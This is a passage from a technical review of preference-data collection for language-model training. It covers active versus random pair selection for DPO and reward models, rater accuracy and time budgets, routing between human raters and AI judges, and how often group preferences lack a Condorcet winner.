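DTS found excellent responses, as it was designed to. To identify the best response, it has to compare top candidates with each other, so it ends up with pairs such as one scored 4.86 and 4.58. A language model learns little from such a pair because the rejected response is also very good and may differ from the preferred one only in details. A pair scored 4.75 and 1.97 shows the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

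InfoMax failed for another reason. The small, older models were erratic, so the ensemble's uncertainty was highest for their responses, and InfoMax selected them often. The preferred responses in its pairs scored 3.67 on average, worse than a response picked at random (4.04). DPO therefore moved the language model towards mediocre answers.

The quality of the preferred response can't explain all the differences in gains. Best of four and DRTS had equally good preferred responses, but DRTS paired them with much worse ones and gained more than three times as much. Extra contrast seems to stop helping at some point, since MaxMin had the largest difference between paired responses and gained slightly less than DRTS. This fits the argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the difference only needs to be large enough.

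These results don't necessarily contradict the idea that a query is wasted if the model can already predict the answer, because in this experiment the ensemble makes the predictions and a different model learns from the pairs. The ensemble may predict with high confidence which response is better while the language model still doesn't tend to write responses like the better one.

But if the ensemble is already sure, the developer may not need a rater. DeltaQwen had the highest language-model gain without using any judgments. It also had by far the lowest reward-model gain, which the researchers attribute to the lack of variety in its pairs. When every pair comes from the same two models, a reward model could learn to recognise the larger model's style and little else.

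### How far the gains extend

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. Over five runs with different random seeds, DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB 0.101, both well above the standard deviation of 0.006 that each showed between runs.

The reward-model results are less clear. InfoMax led random pairs by 0.019, and Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. DeltaUCB led random pairs on all four collections of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.061. But over the five runs, its average gain was 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. Random selection may already provide most of the variety that a reward model needs.

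Much of the language-model gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses. Without it, DRTS still leads random pairs, but by a smaller margin, with an average gain of 0.083 compared with 0.036.

The training method also matters. The team repeated the test with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that learn from the same kind of data. Random pairs gained 0.123 with IPO and 0.166 with SimPO, while DRTS gained 0.158 and 0.181. With SimPO, the difference is no larger than the standard deviation between runs. But random pairs only did this well with large datasets, so DRTS still needed fewer labels.

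A clear difference also requires some bad responses. When the team limited the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS's gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. A pool of five large and five small models still gave a gain of 0.090. A developer who samples every response from one strong model may have few clearly different pairs to choose from.

The main experiments used the judge instead of human raters. On one benchmark, the judge and humans made the same choice 62.7% of the time. They would probably agree more often on pairs as different as those DRTS selects, so the advantage of clearly different pairs may carry over to human raters better than a result that depends on similar pairs would.

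### An active method that random pairs often beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random selection when the model being trained writes all the candidate responses. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using DPO on fresh responses at every step. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 acted as raters. Both methods used the same number of queries, and the researchers measured how often each trained model's responses beat those of its starting version.

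They tested a single active method, adapted from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). It has two stages:

1. Rank prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, estimated as the average of −ln π(*y*) over several responses, and keep the prompts with the highest values.
2. Among those prompts, choose the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

The first stage uses entropy, which is high when the model could respond to the prompt in many ways, and the second favours pairs that the model already separates most clearly. Neither stage measures doubt about which response a rater will prefer, so the experiment can't rule out the ensemble methods that select pairs by disagreement.

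Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with GPT-5 judges, where it led by 3 to 19 percentage points. On general instructions with GPT-5 as the judge, for example, the seven-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after active selection. Active selection did better in most of the other combinations on harmlessness, but many of those differences were tiny or varied greatly between runs.

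Active selection took 181 seconds for each cycle of querying and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This 20-fold difference matters when an AI judge answers almost for free. If an expert needs an hour for each comparison, three minutes of computing matters little, and the more serious objection to active selection is that it didn't consistently improve results.

Active selection helped most clearly by preventing collapse, in which a model loses its general abilities while its win rate stays high. In one run with the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, yet the judge preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time. On harmlessness, random selection lowered Gemma's accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than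 half a point.

Even this benefit was inconsistent. On general instructions, a Llama model scored by one judge lost 9.4 points on average with active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs. Each average covers only three runs, and the large standard deviations suggest that one or two collapsed runs account for most of the loss.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models have already learned so much that random samples of their own responses are enough to train them further. They didn't test this explanation directly, for example by comparing strong and weak models that were otherwise alike.

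### Labels from a simulator and from a crowd

A study of simulated robots tests more directly whether the source of the labels matters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained small reward models on 12 control tasks, such as walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Each query compared two clips of 50 time steps. After eight starting answers, the learner chose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000.

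In the main experiments, a program answered the queries using each task's true reward and a Bradley-Terry model, which made roughly 5% to 15% of the answers wrong. For each of five ways of representing uncertainty, the researchers compared random queries with queries chosen by information gain, which is the mutual information defined earlier. Their summary measure reflects how quickly the reward model's predictions improved over the 60 queries.

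| Way of representing uncertainty | Active minus random | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of five models | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF, the researchers' own method | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the five methods, but it did not clearly help PreferenceEKF, the researchers' own method. By these averages, PreferenceEKF did better with random queries than the ensemble did with active ones. Improving how the reward model is trained can therefore save more queries than choosing the queries carefully.

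The selection rule also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik chose queries by ensemble disagreement or by entropy, the two best methods did no better than with random queries, even though the labels were still synthetic.

They then replaced the synthetic answers with labels from a crowd of human raters, on the same 12 tasks. None of the five methods did better with active queries than with random ones. They report this result only as a plot, with five runs per task instead of 12 and no significance tests. All the reward models also predicted the raters' choices poorly, which left little room for one selection method to do better than another.

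Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the crowd's members had different preferences, while their methods suit a single rater. The experiment can't confirm this. People may also have judged the clips by something other than the task's reward, or made errors that don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Labels from one person would help separate these explanations.

### Two results from the same human comparisons

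Choosing which pairs to show can sometimes reduce the number of comparisons needed, even when the raters are human. Two studies show this using the same dataset, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested several methods for choosing 4,096 of these comparisons. For each query, a method scored 16 random comparisons for informativeness and selected the one with the highest score. Uncertainty sampling, Thompson sampling and ensemble variance did not beat random selection.

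To find out why, they replaced the human answers with those of a trained model whose exact preference probabilities they knew. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error never exceeded 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained language model.

Two years later, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reported a method that needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the same Reddit comparisons and 68% fewer on comparisons of news summaries. The method's ensemble also relied on a single pretrained model, so using only one doesn't by itself prevent active selection from working.

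Their method scores each pair by

information gain + *β* × prompt diversity,

where *β* sets the balance between the two terms. The diversity term is higher for prompts unlike those already chosen. This matters because developers send queries to raters in batches. The information gain of every pair stays fixed while the method fills a batch, so without the second term it could pick many similar pairs that would all teach the model the same thing. The diversity term changes after each choice and steers the next one elsewhere.

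Melo and colleagues' method also beat other Bayesian selection rules that lacked this term, which supports their explanation. But the two Reddit studies also used different language models, numbers of candidates and measures of success. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy, while Melo and colleagues measured how well the predicted probabilities fitted the answers.

### Why the findings conflict

The largest reported saving is the tenfold reduction by Asghari and colleagues. The table sets it beside the other results.

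| Study | Goal | Candidates | Selection rule | Rater | Compared with random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asghari and colleagues | Better responses, through a reward model | 16 responses from the current model | Ensemble variance | Reward model | Large gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Better responses, through DPO | 30 different models | InfoMax | AI judge | Worse |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Better responses, through DPO | 30 different models | DRTS, DeltaUCB | AI judge | Large gain |
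| Oh and colleagues | Better responses, through DPO | Responses from the current model | Uncertain prompts, then large margins | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |
| Zhou and Biyik | Accurate reward model | 150,000 pairs of clips | Information gain | Program | Gain for three methods of five |
| Zhou and Biyik | Accurate reward model | Pairs of clips | Information gain | Crowd | No gain |
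| Gleave and Irving | Accurate reward model | 16 existing pairs at a time | Variance and others | People | No gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Accurate reward model | Pool of existing pairs | Information gain plus diversity | People | 33% and 68% fewer labels |

The results conflict partly because the tenfold saving includes the benefit of online learning, while most of the other studies change only the choice of pairs. In the same terms, savings of 33% and 68% are reductions of about 1.5 and 3 times in the number of labels.

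The training method probably explains much of the rest. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the language model learns from the reward model's scores, so it can learn from clear differences while the rater answers questions about uncertain ones. In DPO, the language model trains directly on the pairs the rater judges, and a pair that is useful as a question for the rater may be poor as training data, or the reverse.

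Melikidze and colleagues' results partly support this. InfoMax was worse than random pairs for DPO but no worse for training a reward model. However, nobody has changed only the way the language model learns in Asghari and colleagues' system.

Researchers have also tested the effect of the response pool, but only on rules that seek clear differences. DRTS, for example, lost most of its gain without the small models. The effect on uncertainty rules is conjecture. InfoMax may have done badly because the pool contained erratic models, which isn't a problem when one improving model writes every candidate.

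The pool may also explain why a preference for large margins helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues, since responses from a single model differ less in quality. Oh and colleagues also relied on implicit rewards, which are close to zero for every response early in training and so are a poor guide to quality. Melikidze and colleagues' ensemble used features from a reward model that was already strong. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

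Zhou and Biyik provide better evidence on the uncertainty measure. They changed both the measure and the selection rule while keeping the tasks and labels the same, and both changes affected whether active selection helped. It is still unclear whether the 100-member ensemble of Asghari and colleagues would have succeeded on the Reddit comparisons where Gleave and Irving's ensemble failed.

Only Zhou and Biyik replaced synthetic labels with human ones on the same tasks, and their crowd result could reflect human error, disagreement between people or a poor fit. Melo and colleagues' savings show that human answers don't always remove the benefit, but those savings came from existing comparisons of summaries. None of these studies has shown a tenfold saving with people answering new queries.

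## Asking what raters can judge, and paying for better judgments

A comparison is useful only to the extent that the rater can judge it accurately. Accuracy depends on the pair, the rater and the time they spend, but most of the methods so far assume a fixed amount of noise in raters' answers. A developer can choose pairs that people find easy to judge, or pay for better judgments on the hard ones.

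### Easy to answer, hard to predict

Suppose a household robot needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. A rule that tries to halve the range might ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this example to criticise volume removal, a popular way of choosing queries for robots. Let *p* be the probability that the owner picks the first option, given one possible set of preferences, and let *m* be the average of *p* over all the preferences the robot still considers possible. For two options,

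volume removal = 1 − *m*² − (1 − *m*)² = 2*m*(1 − *m*).

This is highest when *m* is one half, as it always is for two identical options. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same option twice is therefore an optimal query under this rule, although the answer carries no information. They think volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query often stops at a different, more useful query.

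They recommend information gain instead:

information gain = *H*(*m*) − average of *H*(*p*).

This is the mutual information used earlier with ensembles. Here the second term measures how hard the question is for the owner.

For example, suppose the owner's ideal speed is either 2 or 8 metres per second, with equal probability, and an option's score falls by 1 for each metre per second its speed differs from the ideal.

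| Speeds shown | Chance that the owner picks the better one | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 5 | no better one | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 55% | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 2 and 8 | 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.975 |

Volume removal doesn't distinguish between these queries. Information gain strongly favours the last one, because the robot can't predict the answer but the owner can give it almost without error. A query with a clear difference between its options would still add nothing if the robot could already predict the answer.

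The same framework can account for the rater's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a time penalty from each query's information gain and stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for every query. They prove that this is the right time to stop, because a query's expected gain can only shrink as other answers come in. Someone still has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the rater's time is worth.

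Fifteen people took part in two simulations, a driving task and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people worked with a real robot arm. Participants answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each one. They rated how easy each question was on a seven-point scale, and rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In both simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and people preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain.

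The study didn't include random questions. In separate tests with simulated users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so its questions may be easier than volume removal's largely because it avoids that method's worst choices. Information gain also relies on a model of the rater to predict which questions are easy. If the model predicts that people will choose the better option, but they confidently choose the worse one, the rule will still rate the pair as an excellent question.

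### Misjudging the rater

A common model of raters multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a rationality coefficient, *β*. A rater with *β* = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large *β* almost always picks the option with the higher score. Many systems assume *β* is 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the assumed value is wrong.

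Overestimating *β* does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose A's true score is 1 higher than B's, but the rater picks B by mistake. The learner then multiplies the odds that B is better by 1, rather than A, by *e*^*β*. This factor is 2.7 if the learner uses *β* = 1 and 148 if it uses *β* = 5. A learner that underestimates *β* gives each answer too little weight, but it can still recover from mistakes.

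The assumed value also affects which queries the learner chooses. In one simulation, people gave accurate comparisons (*β* = 10) but poor demonstrations (*β* = 0.1). A learner that assumed 1 for both overvalued the demonstrations, and using the correct values to choose queries improved the result considerably. In another simulation, where the assumed value was too high for every kind of feedback, using the correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing queries.

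Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people in a simple navigation game. They estimated each *β* from feedback on tasks where they had told the person what to aim for. Using these estimates helped most when the learner could choose between comparisons and demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because people nearly always judged them correctly. The study can't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere, because the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately made the demonstrations difficult.

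A well-fitted *β* can't describe every kind of error. In simulations of biased people, fitting *β* helped with short-sightedness but not with excessive optimism. *β* also can't go below 0, which means random guessing, so the model can't represent a pair that raters get wrong more than half the time.

### Many quick votes or a few careful ones

The simplest way to improve an answer is to ask more people. If nine raters answer independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

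Σ C(9, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 5 to 9,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of nine. For *p* = 0.7 this is about 90%. For *p* = 0.4 it is about 27%, which is worse than asking one person. With 99 raters it would fall to about 2%.

Suppose each pair gets 45 minutes of rater time. The developer can collect nine five-minute votes or three fifteen-minute votes. The individual vote accuracies below are invented.

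| One quick vote | Majority of nine | One careful vote | Majority of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 90% | 75% | 84% |
| 70% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| 40% | 27% | 45% | 43% |
| 40% | 27% | 60% | 65% |

In the first two rows, careful votes are the better choice only if the extra ten minutes raise accuracy above about 80%. On a misleading pair, even a small improvement in accuracy is enough, partly because fewer votes reinforce the wrong answer less.

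For close pairs, which need many votes anyway, raising accuracy from 55% to 65% triples the gap between accuracy and 50%. By the inverse-square rule, this cuts the number of votes needed to about a ninth, so it is worth paying up to nine times as much per vote, whether for more time or for an expert. If quick votes are right less than half the time, collecting more of them cannot replace the expert.

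The calculation changes when the goal is to train a reward model, because the nine votes can go to nine different pairs. Xu, Parmar and colleagues prove a bound in *COACT* (2026) in which a label with a random error rate *ε* counts as (1 − 2*ε*)² of a correct label. Nine quick labels on different pairs, each with a 30% error rate, then count as 9 × 0.16 = 1.44 correct labels. Using all nine votes on one pair gives a single label with a 10% error rate, which counts as only 0.64. Three careful labels with a 15% error rate count as 1.47, about the same as the nine quick ones. These figures assume errors are random. If raters share a bias, the reward model will learn it from either kind of label.

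Raters' votes aren't fully independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to check whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time, but five independent raters who were each right 75.1% of the time should have reached about 90%. Ties counted as "inaccurate", which may explain part of the shortfall. Another likely reason is that some sentences were misjudged by most raters. If raters were right 85% of the time on four fifths of the sentences and 35% on the rest, single ratings would average 75%, while majorities of five would reach only 83%.

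A later round of the same study provides a rough comparison with slower work. The pool of raters had more practice by then and completed about 13 ratings an hour instead of 25. Single ratings without AI assistance were right 82.7% of the time. Each took under five minutes, while the earlier 5.5 ratings took about 13 minutes in total and were slightly less accurate. This wasn't a controlled test of speed, since practice may have mattered more than time, and the rate of 13 an hour also includes raters who had AI assistance.

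A better interface can also make raters more accurate. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks long responses into separate claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two responses. In a test with 160 crowd workers, this raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, or 6.4 points for raters who were unsure, and added 18 seconds per comparison. If people were right 70% of the time beforehand, the overall gain would justify the extra time once an ordinary comparison took more than about half a minute. But the test measured accuracy against choices other people had made earlier, so it can't detect errors that both groups share. The researchers also say that the interface is unsuitable for judging tone or style.

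The cost of careful work varies widely. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, which cost $0.10 to $0.70. A second or third opinion is cheap at those prices, but would be a major expense for the hour-long expert comparisons in GDPval. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial data gave almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs did help.

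### Choosing who answers

Developers usually send a query to whichever rater is available. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) instead picks queries at random and chooses which rater answers them. In simulations, *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) found that a learner that chose its raters consistently earned more reward than one assigned raters at random. The learner with random raters usually failed to identify the best option.

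Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the query and the rater together. Each rater has a separate *β* for each subject, so a lawyer may be reliable on legal questions and less so on music. If *z* is the difference in features between two responses, one answer adds

*β*² *p*(1 − *p*) *zz*ᵀ

to the information about the reward model's parameters, where *p* is the predicted chance that this rater prefers the first response. At each step, the algorithm picks the combination of pair and rater that most increases the determinant of the total information. This is D-optimal design again, now with a choice of rater.

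They also prove that the most reliable rater isn't always the most informative. The factor *β*² *p*(1 − *p*), shown here for two raters and two pairs, explains why.

| Difference in score | Rater with *β* = 1 | Rater with *β* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | right 55% of the time, factor 0.25 | right 60% of the time, factor 0.96 |
| 3 | right 95% of the time, factor 0.045 | right 99.8% of the time, factor 0.010 |

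An answer from the more reliable rater provides almost four times as much information as one from the less reliable rater on the close pair, but less than a quarter as much on the easy pair. On the easy pair, the more reliable rater would pick the better response whether the difference was 3 or 6, so we learn little about its size from the answer. The less reliable rater occasionally errs, and those errors indicate roughly how large the difference is. For any pair, the most informative rater is one who is right about 92% of the time.

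Liu and colleagues conclude that people outside the legal profession can add useful information about legal questions. This conclusion applies to measuring how much better one response is than another, and it depends on knowing how often each rater errs and on the errors following the formula. A developer who only wants to know which response is better should always prefer the more reliable rater.

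In a simulation with 20 raters, 10,000 candidate pairs and a budget of 1,000 queries, choosing the pair reduced the average estimation error more than choosing the rater. The error was 3.30 when choosing neither, 2.16 when choosing only the rater, 1.48 when choosing only the pair and 1.25 when choosing both.

The results on human data were much closer. Liu and colleagues used recorded ratings from PRISM and divided the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They trained reward models on 5,000 selected comparisons, had each model pick the best of two to four responses, and checked how highly people had rated its picks. With queries in batches of 50, the average rating was 69.7 for joint selection and 68.7 for random selection. Choosing only the raters gave 69.3, and choosing only the pairs gave 68.4, slightly worse than random. With batches of 100, joint selection led random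 selection by only half a point.

The researchers did not send new questions to people in this test. They also had to estimate each group's reliability from existing answers, which a new project would have to pay for first. Their model assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences and differ only in how consistently they express them. A group with different values would therefore look unreliable, and the algorithm might stop sending that group questions about the subjects on which it disagrees with everyone else.

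Reliability can also be estimated during training, as *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) does for simulated trainers who mark an agent's actions as right or wrong. The method reverses feedback from a trainer who is right less than half the time, so even consistently wrong answers are useful. But each trainer has a single reliability score for all questions. If a person is right on most questions and wrong on one kind, the method gives the wrong answers as much weight as the right ones.

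### Dividing the work between people and AI

The developer can reserve expensive judgments for cases where a cheaper judge is likely to fail. Jain and colleagues tested this with human raters and an AI fact-checker that searches the web. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for majorities of crowd workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while crowd workers were right 71.3% of the time. Sending those 280 sentences to crowd workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on a new set.

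The AI made about 236 errors. About 125 of them were on sentences that no person saw because the AI's confidence was above the threshold, so better human raters couldn't have corrected them.

In several other studies, the stronger judge is a model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a small preference model on 6,766 pairs and sent its uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model. Their uncertainty measure increases with a pair's distance from the training data but doesn't account for how close the two responses are, because a better judge can't settle a pair on which people simply disagree.

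On RM-Bench, a difficult test for reward models, the small model alone chose the right response 68.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 88.1% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number of random pairs. With about 11% of pairs, the figures were 71.6% and 70.0%. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on the uncertain pairs, so part of the advantage disappears when cost is measured in time instead of calls.

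The effect on language models trained with this feedback was smaller. With about 18% of comparisons going to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of contests on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 28.5% under random routing and 28.1% with no judge. The researchers suggest sending uncertain pairs to people as well, but they didn't test this.

The COACT method of Xu and colleagues also targets confident errors. A language model answers each question eight times, and COACT labels the most common answer as better and the least common as worse. When the answers mostly agree, the model usually trains on this label directly. In each round, an "oracle" checks 300 other pairs. Some come from questions on which the answers disagreed, and others are confident cases whose questions look unlike any the oracle has already confirmed.

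In that second group, 83% to 87% of the confident labels were wrong, depending on the dataset, compared with 70% to 74% when the researchers chose the least consistent of the confident cases. After four rounds, a Llama model with eight billion parameters solved 43.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 39.4% using the best competing selection rule and 34.6% using random pairs. Part of this gain came from the model's own labels and from extra questions it generated. Without either, the method scored 36.4%.

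The paper presents COACT as collaboration between humans and AI, but no people judged the pairs in its main experiments. The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. The results show that checking can work well with a reliable judge, and mathematics problems with known answers are a favourable case. *RLTHF* (2025) proposes a similar process with human raters. A language model labels everything first, a reward model trained on those labels helps find the likely mistakes, and the raters correct them.

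A budget can also pay for correct answers instead of comparisons. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) derive a method for dividing a fixed budget between the two in *Labels or Preferences?*. Paying for answers is an option when an expert can write down the right one, but not when the question is which of two acceptable responses people prefer.

### The questions that raters can't answer

The main objection to easy questions is that they leave the hardest behaviour unsupervised. Raters may be able to judge short programs but not long ones, yet a reward model trained on the short programs will still score the long ones. Information gain assigns a low value to any pair the rater would find hard, however important the answer is.

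The usual reply is that hard questions need a better judge. A rater who is right 40% of the time doesn't supervise the behaviour either, and taking the majority of nine such votes makes the training label less accurate. The developer should set those pairs aside for raters with more time, more expertise or better tools.

Jain and colleagues tested one such tool by giving people different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them only the search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy with the evidence was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without it.

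Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict as well helped more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation may defer to it and add nothing to the AI's judgment.

In a follow-up round, the majority vote of raters who saw search results and quotations was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which raised the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. But some of these raters had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In the final round, when raters had more experience, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether a tool still helps the people who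 use it.

These tests were possible because the researchers had high-quality labels to check against. Tasks that no one can yet judge reliably have no such labels, so it is much harder to tell whether a new tool makes raters more accurate or only more confident.

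## How often no option beats all the others, and what then goes wrong

Searching for a Condorcet winner works only if one exists. Zoghi and colleagues consider this assumption too restrictive in practice. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021), in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits*, call it rather mild compared with others in the field, but add that many applications can't guarantee that it holds.

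### Where researchers have looked

| Source | Options | Whose preferences | Condorcet winner? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoghi and colleagues | Up to 136 search rankers | Simulated users who keep reading after a good result | Less often as the list grows, and none among all 136 |
| Zoghi and colleagues | The same 136 rankers | Two other kinds of simulated user | Yes |
| Mohankumar and Khapra | 7 to 28 text-generation systems | People | Yes, in all 13 datasets |
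| Komiyama and colleagues | 16 kinds of sushi | 5,000 people in Japan | Yes, with no cycles |
| Gharat and colleagues | Eight text-to-image models | Chatbot Arena users | Yes |

Each search ranker in the first two rows orders documents by a single feature, such as PageRank. Zoghi and colleagues simulated 400,000 comparisons for every pair of rankers, using experts' relevance labels to generate the clicks. They then drew 10,000 random subsets of each size and counted how many contained a ranker that beat all the others in the subset. That share fell rapidly as the subsets grew.

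Sampling noise can't explain this, because with 400,000 comparisons the standard error of each win rate is below 0.001. Komiyama and colleagues drew sets of 16 rankers from the same matrix and excluded any set with a gap below 0.005. Some of the remaining sets still had no winner.

However, the result depends on the simulated user. With the other two kinds of user, one ranker beats all 135 others. A random subset of *K* rankers includes that ranker with probability *K*/136, so a long list will probably contain a ranker that beats the rest. Zoghi and colleagues suspect that users who read further down the results are more likely to produce cycles.

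The text-generation results come from real human judgments, but they cover only 13 datasets. If one dataset in five lacked a winner, all 13 would still have a winner about 5% of the time. The recorded votes are also a sample. The TL;DR summaries have 4,809 votes for 55 pairs, or about 87 per pair. A system that raters in general prefer to another 52% of the time would trail it in 87 votes about 35% of the time, so the winner in the recorded votes may not be the winner among all raters.

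### What makes a cycle likely

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A cycle can't happen if more than half of the raters share one ranking, because the majority then always follows that ranking.

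A mix of tasks can create a cycle, just as a mix of raters can. If A, B and C were chatbots, and each of the three rankings held for a third of the prompts, the chatbots would form the same cycle even if all raters agreed on every prompt. This may be why single-feature rankers form cycles, since each feature suits some searches better than others.

Cycles among three options would be fairly rare by chance alone. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) considered all the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these divisions produce a cycle. The figure for real raters could be much lower if they mostly agree about quality, or higher if they fall into groups with opposing tastes.

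Adding an option to a list can leave the list without a winner, but only if the new option beats the current winner and loses to something else. Because weak options don't beat the winner, a long list of mediocre systems below one excellent system is more likely to have a winner than a short list of similar systems.

Near-ties make a winner fragile, because a small change in opinion can reverse one of its victories. They also make a winner hard to see. If *K* options are exactly equal and a developer estimates every pair separately, each result is a coin flip. The probability that one option appears to beat all the others is

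*K* / 2^(*K*−1),

which is 75% for three options and 2% for ten. An estimated matrix with no winner may therefore only mean that the top options are about equally good.

Saad and colleagues relax the assumption slightly in one of their proofs. They allow a "weak" winner, which can tie with some options but can't lose to any, as long as every other option loses to at least one.

### When no reward model fits

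If no pair is exactly tied, the lack of a winner that beats all the others always means there is a cycle. But a cycle can also exist when there is a winner. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all three. A search for the best response can succeed there, but a reward model can't represent all the preferences.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Representing them means giving the higher score to the response the majority prefers in each pair. This is a much weaker requirement than fitting the Bradley-Terry formula, because the model doesn't have to predict the size of the majority.

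If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no scores can fit, because A would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, the responses can be ranked from best to worst, and the model can score them by rank. Checking groups of three is enough, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do.

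Standard training may fail to find a suitable reward model even when one exists. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, there is no cycle and blue is the majority's favourite, yet ordinary reward learning ranks red above blue.

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their assumptions are as follows:

- A fixed number of raters, at least three, each have a strict ranking of all the responses.
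- Each rater's ranking is an independent random draw. The rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the responses' weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on.
- The weights stay between two fixed positive limits, so no response becomes overwhelmingly better as the list grows.
- The group prefers whichever response most of these raters rank higher.

Cycles become very likely as the number of responses grows. With three equally weighted raters, three responses form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 1 in 18. If all combinations are equally likely and we divide *n* responses into separate groups of three, the probability that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)^(*n*/3). This is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300.

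The probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. With three raters and *n* responses, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many responses. It still approaches zero even if one response has a much larger weight than the rest, or if a minority of the raters have arbitrary preferences.

These results say less about real preferences than they may seem to. Under this model, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers response *i* to response *j* is

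*w*(*i*) / (*w*(*i*) + *w*(*j*)),

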